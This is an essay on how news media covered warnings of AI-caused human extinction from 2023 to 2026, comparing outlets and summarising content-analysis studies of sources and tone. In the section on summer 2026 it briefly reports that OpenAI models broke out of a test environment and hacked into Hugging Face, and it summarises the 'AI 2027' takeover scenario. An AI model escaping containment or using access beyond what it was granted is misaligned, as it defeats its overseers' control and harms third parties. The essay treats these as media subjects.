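### Two open letters and a mushroom cloud, spring 2023

In late March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. News coverage again emphasized famous names. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories and named Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose later pointed out that few of the signatures came from the leading laboratories, which is more useful for judging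 the letter (Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*).

Descriptions of the letter grew bolder with time. By the end of May, the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* described it as a call for "a halt" to the next generation of AI, without mentioning the six-month timeframe. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) credited it to more than 30,000 "experts", although the institute had let members of the public sign.

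TIME published the most extreme response on 29 March. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that if the work went ahead everyone would die, "including children who did not choose this". He argued that engineers who build a bridge for a couple of thousand cars have to meet higher standards than anyone applies to AI, and that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. TIME's author page, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists the article under a milder headline, "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", next to a picture of a mushroom cloud. TIME says there that he works on aligning AI and is "widely regarded as a founder of the field", which a hurried reader could take to mean the field of AI.

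TIME labelled the article "Ideas" and included no opposing view. Business Insider then reported it as news, on the authority of a researcher who had given such warnings since the early 2000s. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy wrote that the article had reached a White House press briefing. Another was appalled that a prominent member of their community was calling for pre-emptive military strikes.

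Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, introduced the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 as "yet another warning", but it still made front pages. The BBC's *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'*, a review of the next morning's British papers, lists ten front-page headlines, three of them about the statement: "AI pioneers fear extinction" in the Times, "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity" in the i, and "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'" in the Daily Mail. Other papers led with stories such as the Covid inquiry and Sweden's bid to join Nato. The Independent's *Humans could be wiped out by robots AI pioneers warn* (2023) added robots, which the statement doesn't mention.

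Besides robots, some coverage added claims that were not in the statement. The 22-word statement does not describe how anyone would die, though the Center for AI Safety described several scenarios on its website. The BBC's news report distinguished the statement from the website, but a day later the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* reported that the statement itself "said" AI could be used to build weapons of mass destruction quickly. MPR News' *Leading experts warn of a risk of extinction from AI* (2023) opened by reporting that models "could soon be smarter and more powerful than us" and that it was time to impose limits on them. Neither claim was in the text that the experts had signed.

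Some complaints about such additions go too far. When The Times reported a "possibility that the technology could lead to the extinction of humanity", it was restating the statement's reference to a risk of extinction from AI, but World Socialist Movement's *Cooking the Books 1* objected that the statement doesn't contain this claim. DW handled the problem best, by telling its readers that the statement didn't specify the risks, their severity or who should deal with them.

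### The same statement in two newspapers

Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* had already argued that "prestige news outlets" had begun to promote the same "populist scaremongering" as the British tabloids that wrote about psycho chatbots. The New York Times and the Daily Mail can be compared fairly on this point, because both reported the statement at once and had the same sentence and signatories to work with. Roose wrote the New York Times report, and the Mail's science editor, Allen, wrote its front-page story of 31 May, *A.I. ‘could wipe out humanity’*.

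| | New York Times (Roose) | Daily Mail (Allen) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn" | "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'", with "Threat 'as bad as nuclear war'" |
| What the news is | Executives say in public what some had only said in private | Experts and company bosses say AI could kill everyone |
| How it might happen | Barely explained | Fake news that starts a war, chemical weapons, machines that compete with people |
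| Supporters quoted | Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Sam Altman of OpenAI | David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who signed |
| Sceptics | Unnamed, 37 words out of about 900 | Two, both named, 105 words out of about 500 |
| Last word | Altman, who wants to work with government | A sceptic, who fears people more than machines |

Roose presents the statement as a story about an industry in an odd position, with executives warning of a technology that many of them were "furiously racing to build". Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out". Roose explains how Hendrycks's organisation collected the names, showing the sentence first to a few prominent experts and then to people at the laboratories. He also acknowledges that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" how AI would cause a disaster. Much of the rest of the article describes Altman's proposals, including government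 licences for large models and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. A reader is likely to conclude that the insiders are sincere and that governments should listen to them.

Roose leaves out Altman's own record, which complicates that conclusion. DW reported that Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the EU's planned rules before partly retracting the threat. Roose mentions that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed, but gives no reason. The BBC quoted LeCun as saying that AI researchers' most common reaction to such prophecies was "face palming".

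Allen's version is about the threat itself. Nobody in the article says either of the phrases quoted in the headline and the line below it. British headline writers use quotation marks to show that a claim is somebody else's, but readers may well take the phrases for the signatories' words. The story combines very different dangers to explain how humanity might end. Martyn Thomas, a retired professor of IT, suggests that fake evidence could tip a conflict into nuclear war, which would be people misusing AI that already exists. Although the signatories' statement had nothing to do with sentience, the story then moves to "major concerns" that AI may develop a mind, and to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google dismissed after he said that its chatbot was sentient.

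Allen's tabloid report omits the companies' race to build the technology, which is central to Roose's, but it treats the sceptics better. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute calls the idea of a superior machine intelligence threatening humanity "unrealistic", and Oscar Maldonado of the University of Surrey says a takeover is unlikely with current technology. However, they appear only after about 400 words of alarm, when many readers will have stopped reading. The BBC told its readers in the fourth sentence that others thought the fears "overblown", and later named three of the doubters.

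On this evidence, Techdirt's charge fits the New York Times poorly if it means lurid writing, but better if it means letting the people who issued a warning decide how it was framed. Neither newspaper told readers who funded the Center for AI Safety.

### From "AI 2027" to the summer of 2026

In April 2025 a group of researchers published "AI 2027", a long scenario in which AI systems become all-powerful by 2027 and then exterminate humanity. Matteo Wong discussed it that August in a feature for The Atlantic, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong 2025). "Doomer" is a mostly disparaging name for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely. The headline makes fun of such people, but the subheading describes them as "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", and Wong argues the same in the article.

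Wong calls the scenario "at once fastidious and fan-fictional". It has data, appendices and footnotes, but also invented companies called OpenBrain and DeepCent and a superintelligence that kills people with biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Wong thinks the scholarly presentation made the warning more persuasive than an open letter, and notes that the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it. Two of the scenario's authors told Wong that they had already pushed back their date for superintelligence.

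Most of the people Wong quotes are worried, among them Nate Soares, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell. The main dissenter is Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Mozilla, who says that self-improving models that somehow become conscious are "just not congruent with the reality" of how AI works. She considers a model in a hospital or school dangerous because of its shortcomings. Wong adds that OpenAI's new GPT-5 could not reliably count the letter B in "blueberry". He concludes that the best reason to take the people in his headline seriously is how few people control the technology and how little the public can do about it, which differs from their own argument.

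Other writers thought the alarm was over. Wallace-Wells (2025) recalled the fright of 2023 in *We're already living in the post-A.I. future*, a New York Times newsletter sent the day before Wong's article, and judged that AI might change the world but probably wouldn't remake it. In December, *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduced a feature for MIT Technology Review, described the people warning about AI as "on the back foot" after talk of an AI bubble and GPT-5's disappointing reception. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was still asking in March 2026 why everyone had stopped discussing the apocalypse.

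By August 2026 Wong was alarmed himself. *It May Be Time to Panic About AI* (Wong, 2026) opens like a thriller, with a crisis that "began quietly" on the day in 2024 when OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. The evidence had changed. OpenAI's own researchers had described how its models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website for AI developers. Wong writes that the best models have "near-superhuman hacking powers". He tells readers that AI companies may profit from sounding dangerous, and that OpenAI has a licensing deal with The Atlantic. He says the idea that groups of AI agents could undermine human instructions is speculation, but finds it "far more grounded" than it was a year before.

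The 2026 article has no equivalent of Raji. Wong says he spoke to "independent experts", and he quotes four people from outside OpenAI. One is head of security at an AI coding company. Another works for an AI safety organisation that, as Wong discloses, has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The other two work for the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, the organisations behind the two open letters of 2023. They may well be right about the hacking, but readers can't learn from the article whether any computer scientist found it less alarming.

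### The recurring frames, and which have lasted

Some frames recur in these articles, often several in one piece. The oldest presents the danger as science fiction come true. Hawking and colleagues used it to catch readers' attention. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety used the cartoon film *Wall-E* on its website to explain how people might become helplessly dependent on machines, and the BBC quoted the comparison. A familiar film helps readers picture something that has never happened, but it also brings in conscious, malevolent robots and makes the warning easier to dismiss. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in who counts as sensible, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that at the height of the alarm in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top" with language reminiscent of religion or science fiction. The science fiction frame has weakened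 most, because reporters now have real incidents to open with. Wong states outright in a 2026 article that the threat requires no sentient AI.

It is mainly magazines that portray people who warn about AI as eccentric prophets. Bostrom's smoothies are the best example, but *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, by one of Wong's colleagues at The Atlantic, is harsher. It says that for someone who truly expects superintelligence soon, the rational response probably involves "building a bunker, quitting your job, and joining the cause". Biographical details can help explain a person's interests, but they don't show whether his argument works. A friend from Bostrom's student days, for example, told Khatchadourian that Bostrom's interest in science grew out of a wish to live forever, which may help explain why he thinks so much about the far future. In 2026, Wong identified sources by job title and didn't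 describe their habits, although the word "doomer" is still in use.

Coverage of Geoffrey Hinton shows how the repentant scientist became a standard character. In 2015 he told Bostrom that he didn't expect AI before 2070 and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", and Khatchadourian noted the echo of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. Eight years later Hinton had left Google, and the Daily Mail introduced him as the "Godfather of AI" whose own tools could end civilisation. That same week Business Post's *‘I feel lost’* put Yoshua Bengio's feelings in the headline and his proposals, such as a register of companies that build AI, below it. Regret is good evidence that a scientist is sincere, but not that his predictions are right. The frame had faded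 by summer 2026. The OpenAI researcher whom Wong quotes on the hacking showed little remorse, calling it the most "qualitatively interesting" example of AI capabilities he had seen.

The nuclear comparison also draws on Oppenheimer, whom the Center for AI Safety quoted in its 2023 press release when it compared the moment to the years before the bomb. Russell tells a related story to AI researchers. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard, irritated by the remark, thought of the chain reaction. The story is a good warning against experts who say "never", though it leaves out the inventions that experts correctly doubted. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since governments already control nuclear material by treaty. It fails on evidence, because when Oppenheimer feared in 1942 that a bomb might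 set fire to the atmosphere, physicists could study the question and find the danger unreasonable, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Environmental comparisons are rarer. Bostrom's supporters likened his book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 attack on pesticides, but Carson was writing about chemicals already in use.

Company rivalry has lasted better than any of these frames. The Independent's article mentioned an "IT arms race" in 2014, and the pause letter criticized an "out-of-control race". By 2025, according to Wong, executives were calling Chinese AI a greater threat than rogue AI, which turned the race into an argument for going faster. The frame suits news reporting because journalists can check much of it, including what a company spent, when it released a model and whether it kept a promise about testing. But it can also make the danger look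 like the fault of a few firms, whereas the books behind the warning mostly claim that any builder would face the same problem.

Warnings from company insiders now dominate the coverage. Roose's executives were an early case in 2023, and in April 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) based a whole article on such statements, headlined "We've been warned". It reported that an Anthropic manager said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had set 2028 as the target for a fully autonomous AI researcher. An insider can know such things, and a reporter can at least hold the company to them later. But this kind of coverage relies mainly on the companies for evidence of their own power, and it presents each new statement as a revelation even when the argument is old. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September with a warning about superintelligence,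 Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same.

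## How much of AI coverage concerns extinction, and in what tone

Articles such as Yudkowsky's in TIME became famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often the press warns of extinction. Researchers who have counted AI articles mostly found that such warnings are less common than many critics imply. In their largest sample, from January 2022 to October 2024, about one in 14 of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. Stories about jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination were far more common. None of the counts covers 2025 or 2026.

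### How a content analysis works

Researchers call this kind of counting content analysis. They choose outlets and dates, search a database for words such as "artificial intelligence", and sort the articles they find into categories. These searches also return many irrelevant articles. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and got 48,201 articles, including false matches such as "Air India". Only 8,924 had AI as a central topic. Any percentage depends heavily on which of those two totals it is based on.

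The coding scheme is the list of categories, with a rule for each. Two or more people normally apply it to the same articles separately, and researchers then measure their agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually hope for at least 0.8. A high score shows that the coders understood the rule in the same way, but the rule may still be bad. If the rule is to count every mention of killer robots as an existential threat, coders may agree perfectly and still wrongly count a film review.

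When researchers have thousands of articles to classify, they use software, which makes different mistakes than human readers do. Some programs group articles that share distinctive words, and a person then names each group. This identifies an article's main subject but misses a warning that appears late in the text. Other programs search for a fixed list of words, so they miss dangers that aren't on the list. In the newest method, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads each article and chooses a category.

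A single name or phrase can change how a language model labels a text. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), a paper on political news, cites an experiment in which software scored the tone of identical phrases differently when the researchers changed which politician they were about. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) compares labels that people and three language models gave to French headlines. On whether a headline presented something as a threat, the models' labels matched one another more closely (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) than they matched people's (0.49). All three models labelled one headline as presenting a threat because of the phrase "sense of submersion", about migration, although the headline reported one politician's discomfort with another's remarks. A model that made the same mistake would count an article in which a scientist dismisses the extinction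 warning as an example of the warning.

### A rare subject before ChatGPT

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched five American newspapers from January 2009 to September 2018 and found 2,485 articles containing "artificial intelligence". They drew 399 at random, in proportion to each newspaper's and each year's output. Three graduate students coded these articles, and their agreement averaged 0.8 in a trial on 40 articles. More than half of the 2,485 came from The New York Times, so the results reflect that paper more than the other four.

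Business was the main topic of about a third of the articles. "Threat" was the main topic of 34, or 9%, but Chuan and colleagues don't define the word further, so some of those may have been about something other than extinction. The coders also recorded individual risks and rated how specifically each article described them. The most common were the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and loss of privacy. Articles described all three fairly concretely but were much vaguer about the threat to human existence. A reader of the 2010s who came across the extinction warning probably got little explanation of how extinction might happen.

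Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. The software produced 14 groups, with subjects such as health care, weapons and driverless cars, but none was about extinction. Two people checked 210 articles by hand and agreed with the software's grouping 90% of the time.

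That is weaker evidence than it may seem that extinction was absent from the coverage, because the largest group could easily have included articles about machines taking over. Its 691 articles had "robot", "fiction" and "novel" among their most typical words. Nguyen and Hekman also searched for phrases about the risks of biased data, surveillance, cybercrime and cyberwar, and false information, and found at least one in about 55% of the articles. Their list didn't include extinction, so the search could not have found it.

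*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on coverage before ChatGPT. It analysed 208 articles in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, coded by three graduate students with agreement generally above 0.8. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, 9% mentioned unforeseen risks or a "run-away train", and only five mentioned mass unemployment. Over half complained that AI didn't work well enough, and 90% were mainly about the present. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise the idea as unrealistic. One exception to the generally calm tone was a June 2022 Washington Post article about Google's supposedly sentient chatbot, which raised the question of whether people had "spawned something we cannot govern".

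Vicsek and colleagues published this study in January 2026, but the articles they analyzed date from July 2021 to June 2022, a slow year for AI news. They say that later coverage appears to have amplified predictions of catastrophe.

### More danger after ChatGPT, mostly of other kinds

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, and extracted the 49,120 sentences that mention AI. A program then labelled the kinds of situation each sentence describes, which linguists call semantic frames. In a sentence about artists warning against AI images, for instance, it would mark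 a warning, with the artists as the speaker. Semantic frames are much smaller units than the frames of media research, which concern the angle of a whole story.

The share of articles describing at least one danger-related situation rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Descriptions of someone giving a warning became about three times as common. Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and found that AI was the source of the danger in roughly a third of the earlier sentences and two thirds of the later ones. The remaining sentences were neutral or described AI helping against a danger.

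The sentences often left the danger unclear. Broad or unspecified threats from AI rose from 13% to 28% of the danger-related sentences by one reader's count, and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Unexplained phrases such as "AI risks" became more frequent. Some of these may have referred to extinction and others to cheating in exams, but neither newspaper readers nor the researchers could tell which. This vagueness may partly explain the impression that the press is full of doom, since someone who has heard the extinction warning can read it into any unexplained "danger".

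Ryazanov and colleagues call the newer coverage much more alarmist, but they attribute the increase mainly to particular abuses, such as fraud, and secondarily to unspecified threats. Their danger category also includes crime, deception and weapons. Their sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published the best-known extinction warning, so it misses nearly all the reporting on that statement.

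*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers a longer period, from January 2022 to October 2024, and has a separate category for existential risks. The researchers gathered 42,853 articles about AI from free news sites in 27 countries, although two thirds came from the United States, India and Britain. They used the language model GPT-4o to summarise each negative impact that an article described and to sort the summaries. The model identified negative impacts in 16,312 of the articles. The existential category includes the end of the human race, loss of control over AI that leads to war, and AI that acts against human interests.

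| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual images and hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risks came fifth of six, but the researchers had started with 12 categories and dropped the six that the model couldn't recognise reliably. Two of the researchers had first labelled 1,060 impacts by hand, and in that smaller set existential risks came eighth of 12, with 38 cases.

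The 7.2% is probably a little too high. In a test on the hand-labelled set, the model found 95% of the existential cases, but a quarter of the items it labelled existential belonged in other categories, so it counted about 48 where people had counted 38. If it erred at that rate throughout, the true share would be nearer 6%. The printed instructions to the model also mistakenly define existential threats as unequal access to AI, a definition apparently copied from the category above. Given its test results, the model seems to have relied on the category's name instead.

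The share varied somewhat by region. It was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. In North America it was 6.7%. Societal risks had by far the largest share in every region.

### Left and right

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, looked more closely at politics. It used 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period, this time with a list of seven risks compiled by scholars at MIT. Extinction has no category of its own on that list and falls under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", together with chatbots that break their own rules or don't work. About 20% of the American articles touched on this category, which could easily be misquoted as one article in five being about AI escaping control.

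Allaham and colleagues classified the American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Within the safety category, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind or take control of civilisation. Left-leaning outlets wrote about software too weak to trust, such as a ChatGPT with "crude guardrails". The researchers selected these examples and don't report how many articles followed the pattern. Their 27-country study does give figures, which show a smaller contrast in the same direction. Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. Because both studies drew on the same news database for the same months, the second adds little independent evidence.

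Right-leaning American outlets also gave more attention to other risks than to extinction. Malicious use of AI appeared in 43% of their articles, and for these outlets it often meant the government making AI "woke". Another 36%, with some overlap, covered discrimination and offensive content, including complaints that ChatGPT was unfair to conservatives. The sample contains only about 460 articles from such outlets. Right-leaning outlets in Australia and New Zealand seem to have covered extinction the most, in 23% of articles, but the sample has so few of their articles that a handful could produce that figure.

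### A gloomy tone, and gloomy newspapers

An article can be pessimistic about AI without mentioning extinction, so tone must be measured separately. The tone of coverage in the 2010s was mixed. Chuan and colleagues found benefits in 53% of articles and risks in 48%. They also found more negative articles as coverage grew, especially in 2018. Nguyen and Hekman likewise found that tone became more critical over the decade, and that The New York Times and The Guardian were slightly more negative than the technology sites Wired and Gizmodo.

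In the year before ChatGPT, 46% of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied stressed AI's benefits and 37% stressed its drawbacks. The Wall Street Journal leaned towards benefits and The Washington Post towards drawbacks. Few articles in these two papers or The New York Times made grand promises, and disappointment with AI was more common than excitement about it. Complaints were mostly about AI's clumsiness rather than the prospect of it taking over the world. The New York Times, for example, presented IBM's Watson system as a lesson in hubris.

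Piper and Pearman asked whether negative coverage of AI reflects views of AI or a generally negative press. They used two language models to identify the moral of each article published between January 2022 and September 2024. In North American newspapers the moral was more often about risk, greed or scepticism, while in Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern ones it was more often about progress or cooperation. They also measured the tone of 4,000 articles that their search returned but their filter rejected as not really about AI. In North America, 41% of those were negative, compared with 33% of the AI articles. After they adjusted for differences in tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals shrank from 15 percentage points to 5.

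Much of the gloom in North American AI news is therefore common to newspaper coverage in general. The comparison is imperfect because many of the rejected articles presumably mentioned AI in passing and so don't represent the news as a whole. The two models also agreed only modestly on which keywords summed up the morals. Even so, the result counts against the view that American editors have singled out AI for bad news.

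The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit of The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They say all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its outcome as open, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over the result. They call this "mediated technological drama" and count journalists among the actors. They think it is too simple to say that journalists hyped AI. Comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons or climate change were common in all three newspapers, though the university gives no figure.

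Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as unavoidable, journalists ended up serving the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who want to resist it. His point about drama helps explain how a newspaper could print few extinction warnings and still leave readers uneasy. An article about regulation that compares AI to the atom bomb in passing suggests mortal danger without making a claim that a coder would record as an existential risk.

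### Why the results seem to conflict

Most of the disagreement between studies of AI coverage disappears when they are compared. Their headline findings alone could suggest that the press ignores extinction, that it has become alarmist, or that it is merely cautious.

| Study | Latest articles | Outlets | Where an extinction warning would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | September 2018 | Five US newspapers | Under "threat", and among the listed risks |
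| Nguyen and Hekman | May 2021 | Two newspapers, two technology sites | In no category |
| Vicsek and colleagues | June 2022 | Three elite US newspapers | Among the costs of AI |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2023 | 18 popular free sites | Among dangers of every kind |
| University of Manchester | September 2023 | Three newspapers in three countries | In the drama, as a nuclear or climate comparison |
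| *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* | October 2024 | Free sites in 27 countries | In its own category, with loss of control |
| Allaham and colleagues | October 2024 | Free sites in six countries | With unreliable software |

The dates matter most, because ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023 fall in the middle of the list. The outlets matter too. The New York Times is in the first three samples and the Daily Mail is in none of them, while Ryazanov and colleagues included the Mail and left out the Times because it charges for access. The two largest studies also had to skip articles behind paywalls, so they probably missed many of the long magazine features that cover the extinction warning most fully.

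The share of coverage that concerns existential risk also depends on what is counted, as the 27-country study shows. Existential risks appear in 7.2% of its articles about harm, or roughly 1,180 articles, which is 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. Of the individual harms that the researchers labelled by hand, 3.6% were existential. All three percentages are correct, so a writer could cite 7.2% to argue that the press is obsessed with doom or 2.8% to argue that it neglects the danger. The 28% and 30.5% for unspecified threats after ChatGPT are not comparable with these figures, because they are shares of sentences already chosen for mentioning danger.

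### Share, prominence and reach

All these figures measure the proportion of articles or sentences that mention something. None adjusts for prominence (the position, length and headline size an editor gives a story) or reach (how many people see it). In a content analysis, each British front-page story about the 2023 extinction statement would count the same as a short item at the bottom of the business page.

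The share of AI articles containing danger-related language also doesn't show how many there were. In the sample that Ryazanov and colleagues collected, AI articles rose from 132 a month before ChatGPT to 842 a month after it. The share with danger-related language rose by only seven percentage points, but that works out to an increase from about 50 such articles a month to about 377. A regular visitor to those sites could have seen more than seven times as many alarming stories, so people who felt in early 2023 that such stories were suddenly everywhere had good reason to. Vicsek and colleagues make a related argument about hype, which they think matters most when the total amount of coverage is large as well as growing.

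Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 duplicates and near-duplicates, almost a third of everything they had retrieved. That is sensible for studying what journalists write, but readers see the copies, and a dramatic story from a news agency can appear on dozens of sites at once. An average over nearly three years can also hide a week in which one warning led every bulletin, and people tend to remember such weeks.

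The latest articles in any of these samples date from October 2024, before Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026 and the British prime minister's warning that November. Piper and Pearman published their study in October 2026, but their articles stop in September 2024. Extinction may well take up a larger share of AI news now, since reporters have had real incidents to cover and senior politicians to quote. Karl Bode's September 2026 complaint about doom in the press concerned a period that none of these studies covers, so the 7.2% figure is not evidence against it.

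## Who is quoted, and what the reader is told about them

News stories almost always attribute extinction warnings to a particular person, so readers' trust in a warning depends on who that person is and what the reporter says about them. Researchers who have counted the sources in AI news find that company staff, and academics with company ties, get far more space than other people with relevant knowledge. Critics add that reporters often leave out what these sources stand to gain, how their earlier forecasts turned out and what future they hope AI will bring.

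### Whom reporters call

Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined AI reporting in six British news outlets over eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' new products, announcements and initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the individual sources, nearly twice the share of universities and six times that of government, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The Reuters Institute, which published the study, misreported the 33% in its own summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, as the share of articles based on industry sources. The two figures could differ a good deal, because one article can quote several people from different sectors.

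A story about a new running shoe will naturally quote the company that makes it. The study therefore shows whom technology reporters were used to calling five years before the extinction statement, not how they choose sources for a story about a warning.

The AI academics mentioned in the press often have industry ties, so they are not always an independent alternative to company spokespeople. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the scholarly citations. More than half of the 300 had no mentions at all, while the ten most mentioned in each country received at least 70% of the mentions. The number of scholarly citations an academic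 had showed no detectable relation to the number of press mentions.

British technology journalists explained in interviews how this happens. Companies have large press offices, and one reporter estimated getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. A reporter on deadline goes back to whoever answers quickly and speaks well, because a new source may not give a usable quote. Other outlets then reuse the quote. A tabloid reporter described rewriting material that someone else had gathered as "bridging the line with stealing". So one good interview can make a researcher look like the person everyone consults.

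Brennen and colleagues caution that academics' prominence may also have led to their industry ties, since technology companies were hiring the most prominent academics. Either way, describing someone only as a "professor" is incomplete if a company also pays them.

The same pressures probably help the larger safety institutes. MIRI has communications staff, so it can return a reporter's call as quickly as a company can. A lecturer who thinks the danger is exaggerated may take longer to reply because they have a class to teach.

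### Who gets to interpret AI

*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) measured which sources had standing, meaning that they voiced an interpretation of AI rather than only being mentioned. Eleven coders examined 1,588 articles from eight newspapers, a quality paper and a tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business sources 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%. Business sources and scientists together supplied two thirds of the interpretations that did not come from journalists.

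Zai and colleagues also used software to count the people and organisations in the articles. Politicians ranked first, with 32.8%, and journalists fourth, with 14.6%. The software looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, so it included ministers who acted in a story without giving any view of AI, and missed most reporters, who seldom name themselves. The human count is the better guide to standing. It also suggests that a reporter's own wording matters at least as much as the choice of sources, a point most criticism of sourcing overlooks.

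The sample ends 13 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At that time, politicians and business sources were the most euphoric about how AI would transform the world, while apocalyptic views were relatively common among campaigners, citizens and experts from outside science. Six months later, company heads signed a warning about extinction from AI, so journalists could quote the same people expressing both euphoria and alarm.

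*Selective Perspectives*, Barakat's study of The New York Times after ChatGPT's release, found that 67% of the people the newspaper quoted about AI worked in commercial technology and 6% in civil society. The newspaper often framed company people as "experts" and academics and campaigners as "outside experts", and it tended to present the outsiders as critics whatever they were saying. According to Tech Policy Press, the study covered only three months of articles, from January to March 2024. The project behind it wants reporters to quote more people from outside industry, which gives the project an interest in the result.

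### Sources in stories about extinction

None of those studies separates coverage of extinction from other AI news. The closest attempt is *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making* (Horváthová, 2025), a master's dissertation from the London School of Economics. Horváthová collected 196 British newspaper articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release that raised the idea of AI destroying or taking control of humanity. Most mentioned it only in passing. She then analysed five of the articles closely, from the Daily Mail, The Independent, The Guardian, The Times and a Scottish regional newspaper.

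The five articles relied heavily on a few people, such as Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton, and mostly presented academics and executives as one group of experts. All the sources were men from rich Western countries. Only an opinion piece by Stephen Marche, the novelist who later reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for The New York Times, seriously questioned the motives of the people warning about AI. All five articles mentioned people or institutions involved with effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the money for AI safety, but none mentioned the movement itself.

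Five articles can show that reporters sometimes leave this out, but not how often. Horváthová openly opposes the focus on "distant and abstract" dangers, and another reader might have chosen or interpreted the articles differently. The dissertation also wrongly names Nick Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute and wrongly describes Altman as a prominent effective altruist, so fewer than five of the articles may have a real link to the movement.

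### Claims taken at face value

Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the 2018 study, was director of the Reuters Institute when he wrote *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Drawing on this kind of research, he argues that industry sources tend to lead the reporting and that journalists often accept claims about what AI can or might one day do without checking them. He cites a review of 30 studies that found mostly positive evaluations of AI and an emphasis on economics. He acknowledges that some coverage is sensational and full of killer robots, but thinks it is far from typical.

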